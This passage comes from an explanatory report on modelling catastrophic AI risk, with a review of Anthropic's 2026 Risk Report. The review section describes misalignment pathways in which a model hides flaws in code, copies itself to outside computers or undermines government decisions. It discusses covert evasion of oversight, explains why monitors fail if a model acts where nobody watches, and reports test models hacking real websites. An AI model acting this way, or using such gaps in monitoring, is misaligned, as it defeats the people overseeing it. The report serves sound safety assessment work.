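Someone then has to watch for that news in incident databases, threat reports and logs of how people use the AI. The experts did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that events should trigger updates in addition to any regular schedule. Good reasons to update would include a much more capable AI, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption.

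### What agreement between models is worth

Two teams can model the same risk separately and compare results. Suppose a second team believes that each criminal chooses one way in, that half choose email, and that each successful attack costs $10 million. Each safeguard in the table halves the success rate of the step it addresses.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Annual harm | $44 million | $106 million |
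| Saved by offline backups | $22 million | $53 million |
| Saved by better email filters | $14 million | $35 million |
| Saved by faster repair of software flaws | $7 million | $18 million |

The totals differ by more than a factor of two, but both teams rank backups first, filters second and repairs third. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of agreement a good sign, and think it may matter more for decisions than an accurate total. If the three safeguards cost the same and a government can afford only one, it can choose backups without settling which total is right.

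It can't use the ranking to decide whether to buy anything. If backups for every company cost $40 million a year, they are a waste of money in the first model and a good investment in the second. The teams also disagree about whether the risk is above the $100 million limit.

Agreement between the models is weaker evidence if the teams have overlooked the same thing. Both models here count only the harm from locked files, but criminals who copy the files and threaten to publish them can still demand money from a company with perfect backups. A third team that starts from police cases, without seeing the first two models, would be more useful than another version of the same formula.

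Jackson and colleagues also discuss combining models statistically. In Bayesian model averaging, which weather forecasters use, each model's forecast gets a weight *w* according to how well that model has predicted past events:

P(event) = w₁ × P₁(event) + w₂ × P₂(event) + …

Weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day and give more weight to the models that did best. For an AI catastrophe there are no past predictions to score, so anyone combining models has to choose the weights by judgement. If one team's model gives a 1 per cent chance and another's gives 10 per cent, equal weights produce 5.5 per cent, a figure that neither team believes. A decision-maker should see both original figures and the assumption that explains the difference.

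### Lower bounds

A risk model that omits some scenarios can justify calling a system too dangerous but not calling it safe. It gives at best a lower bound on total harm, because the omitted scenarios can only add to the total. If the limit is $100 million and the covered scenarios alone cause $150 million of harm, the system exceeds the limit whatever the analyst left out. If the covered scenarios cause $44 million, the total could be under or over the limit, because the omitted scenarios could add $5 million or $500 million.

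This reasoning works for total harm but not for uplift. AI also prevents some harm, for example by finding flaws before criminals do, so an analyst who omits those uses may overstate AI's net effect.

Ranking safeguards requires less information than estimating total harm. In the first model above, backups save $8 million more than email filters. The omitted scenarios would reverse that ranking only if filters saved over $8 million more than backups in those scenarios. This is possible, since filters also stop fraudulent invoices and backups don't. But the analyst only needs to check whether the difference is that large, without estimating every omitted harm.

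Enforcing a threshold, by contrast, may require cautious assumptions and estimates of the upper bound, according to Jackson and colleagues.

### The dispute over numbers

Most of the inputs to a figure such as $44.3 million are guesses, even though it looks like a measurement. Adding detail to a model can make its result seem more accurate while making it depend on increasingly weak assumptions, so participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justified complex models. Some inputs cannot be verified, such as how many criminals will take up a type of crime because of an unreleased AI.

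The freedom to choose among plausible guesses is the more serious problem. A provider that wants to show its model is harmless could lower every input in the ransomware example by a fifth, using 56 groups instead of 70, 4.8 attempts instead of 6, 12 per cent of emails instead of 15, and so on. Each new value is well within its range, and a reviewer might not object to any of them. Yet the estimated annual harm would fall from $44.3 million to $11.7 million, almost exactly the estimate without AI.

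Supporters of numerical estimates can answer that verbal ratings allow the same thing and leave less evidence. A provider that rates a risk "low" has made the same guesses without showing them. A reviewer who has the figures can notice that all seven changes go in the same direction and ask for the evidence behind each. Numbers also make it possible to test a threshold, and they reveal disagreements that verbal ratings hide.

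This answer is convincing only if the provider publishes its inputs, or at least shows them to an independent reviewer. A single percentage with no workings combines the faults of both approaches. Fixing the inputs and the threshold before calculating the total also helps, because nobody can then adjust them to reach a convenient answer. If the evidence is thin, the provider can report a broad band, like those described earlier, which others can still dispute.

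### From an estimate to a decision

Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold of at most a 1 per cent chance per year that a model causes more than $1 billion of damage. A provider estimates the chance at 0.4 per cent, which is below the threshold, but the estimate could easily be wrong. If the provider applies a fivefold safety margin, the estimate must be no higher than 0.2 per cent, so the provider has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

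The Code requires a margin but doesn't specify its size. The provider should base it on how wrong its estimates have been, or on how much competent people disagree. In the ransomware study described earlier, human experts sometimes expected a rise in harm more than ten times as large as simulated experts did, so a margin of a factor of two would be hard to defend there. No margin makes up for missing scenarios, because the provider doesn't know how much harm they would add.

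A capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Anthropic's CoBench test, for example, consists of past problems from the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 diagnosed 62.8 per cent of them, and the company thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would reach about 85 per cent. Such a threshold is quick to check, but the score stays the same if the number of users grows a hundredfold or a safeguard fails, and either could greatly increase the risk. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model and not as its result. A provider can use both a threshold and a risk model by working backwards from the tolerable risk to the test score at which it should stop and reassess.

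A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has a main claim, such as "this model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon", and supporting claims, for example that the model lacks the knowledge or that its filters work, each with evidence. People write a safety case to support a conclusion, while risk modellers try to find out how harm could occur and how much to expect. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it isn't meant to cover all scenarios or estimate their likelihood. A risk model can supply some of the evidence for a safety case.

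Assigning probabilities to the claims in a safety case can also reveal a weakness that a reader who finds every claim convincing might miss. If the argument needs five independent claims to hold and each is 95 per cent likely, the chance that all five hold is only 77 per cent.

In all five older industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, regulators and companies combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees because they don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough. Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe systems.

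### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good document to try these checks on. It covers the company's models as of 15 July and three kinds of catastrophe: misalignment (a model working against what people intend), AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic describes eight pathways for misalignment. For example, a model might hide flaws in code to help later misaligned models, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions in a major government.

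The scenarios exclude a good deal. Mowshowitz notes that the misalignment part leaves out honest mistakes. The assessment would therefore not cover a faulty update that made thousands of products fail. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks have no part of their own. In its first report of this kind, in February, Anthropic likewise chose "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Each report's verdict applies only to the risks it assessed, not to the company's models as a whole.

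Anthropic does not put a number on the probability of catastrophe. For each type of misalignment, it defines the risk as a product:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

It then rates most of these factors in words, such as "low" or "somewhat low". It raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company writes that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood for automated research.

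Verbal risk ratings are hard to multiply. If one reader takes "low" to mean 1 in 10 and another takes it to mean 1 in 100, then multiplying two "low" factors yields 1 in 100 for the first reader and 1 in 10,000 for the second. Mowshowitz sees no strict definition of the ratings and would be inclined to call the same risk "medium".

Anthropic assesses both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add when competitors have similar models.

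**Varying one input.** Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade Anthropic's oversight. The company has observed no plots and infers that there probably are none. It acknowledges that if the models did have such capabilities, many of its other claims would fail, so a reader shouldn't count those claims as separate layers of protection.

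**Testing part of a risk model against experience.** Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably have to attempt harm many times, and that its monitors would catch at least one attempt. Anthropic tested these monitors. Their second stage, which filters out false alarms, reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

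Suppose, with invented figures, that monitors examine and flag a quarter of harmful actions, and the filter keeps 40 per cent of those. Each attempt then has a 10 per cent chance of detection, and 30 independent attempts have a 96 per cent chance of at least one detection. But this result depends more on the attempts being independent than on their number. If the model always acts in a part of the system that nobody monitors, the chance of detection is zero however often it tries.

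In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI. Because these were tests and not everyday internal use, they are only partial evidence about the monitors, but they weaken the general claim that Anthropic would notice.

**Checking an assumption.** *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic found that filters that block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The August report also changes a February rating from "very low" to "low". Anthropic might have found the gap much sooner if a register of assumptions had named a person to confirm each month that the filters covered all traffic.

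**Asking another team.** METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the company had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating. For August, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

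That threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution. Anthropic believes it has not reached that point. The disagreement matters because the company planned to have certain protections in place by the time its models got there, including complete logs of critical AI development work. The disagreement also lends some support to numerical thresholds, since the two organisations might not have discovered it if the threshold had been "substantial acceleration".

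### How other developers compare

Before these risk reports existed, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, compared developers' 2025 safety frameworks with the Code. The table adds the risk assessment grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026.

| Developer | Risk modelling in the 2025 framework | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
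| Anthropic | Maps actors, attack routes and harms; no full list of scenarios | C+ |
| OpenAI | Requires a causal pathway to severe harm; no list of scenarios | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Requires analysis of the main foreseeable paths; no list of scenarios | C+ |
| Meta | Includes scenarios described in words | D+ |
| xAI | Splits work on biological and chemical weapons into five steps, but builds no scenarios from them | D– |
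| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No published framework found | F |

Anthropic has since replaced its framework, and the grades cover more than risk modelling. The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment for its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with outside testers. A developer can evidently earn the top grade by testing models thoroughly, without showing how the results lead to an estimate of harm.

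The definitions of harm in these frameworks also leave gaps. OpenAI's definition covers the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The faulty update in the earlier example cost 10,000 businesses $2 billion in total, which would be far too little to count.

### Who should build and maintain the models

A provider knows its AI model best, but it can't see all the deployments that rely on it. It also has a financial interest in the result of the risk assessment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

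Developers can miss the risk they create together if each assesses only its own marginal risk. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and together these create a 1 per cent annual chance of a terrorist attack that would not otherwise happen. A terrorist needs only one of the models, and if one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another. Each company could therefore truthfully report that its marginal risk is close to zero, and nobody would be responsible for the 1 per cent risk.

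Thresholds have a similar problem. If ten providers each stay just within an annual limit of 1 per cent and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent a year. Someone has to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the providers.

Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured a similar division of work, in which outside evaluators can also extend a developer's model with their own information. They added that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Assigning evaluators at random is one way to stop developers from choosing lenient ones.

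The terms of access matter as much as the choice of evaluator. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. These terms are much better, although they still concern only one company's models.

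Workshop participants looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an example of how to combine results from many independent models. They also saw a weakness in its need for governments to agree on its conclusions, which have tended to understate how fast the climate was changing compared with the higher projections. AI companies and the governments that host them would have similar reasons to prefer low estimates. A smaller technical body could work faster but might find it harder to win trust or get data.

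Such a body wouldn't need access to all confidential information. It could publish the structure of its models and its main conclusions, and share detailed attack scenarios only with people who have a reason to see them. To study shared faults, it would mostly need the inventories described earlier, from vendors and deployers as well as providers. Participants suggested that a neutral organisation collect incident reports, as NASA does for aviation, where companies had hesitated to report directly to their regulator.

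Companies would still hesitate to report risks if a report could be used against them in court. A provider that warns customers of a flaw before it has a fix may help them prepare, but may also give them grounds to sue. Workshop participants therefore proposed legal protection for those who report risks in good faith. Lawmakers would have to keep this protection narrow, so that a company that reported a flaw and then ignored it could still be held liable.
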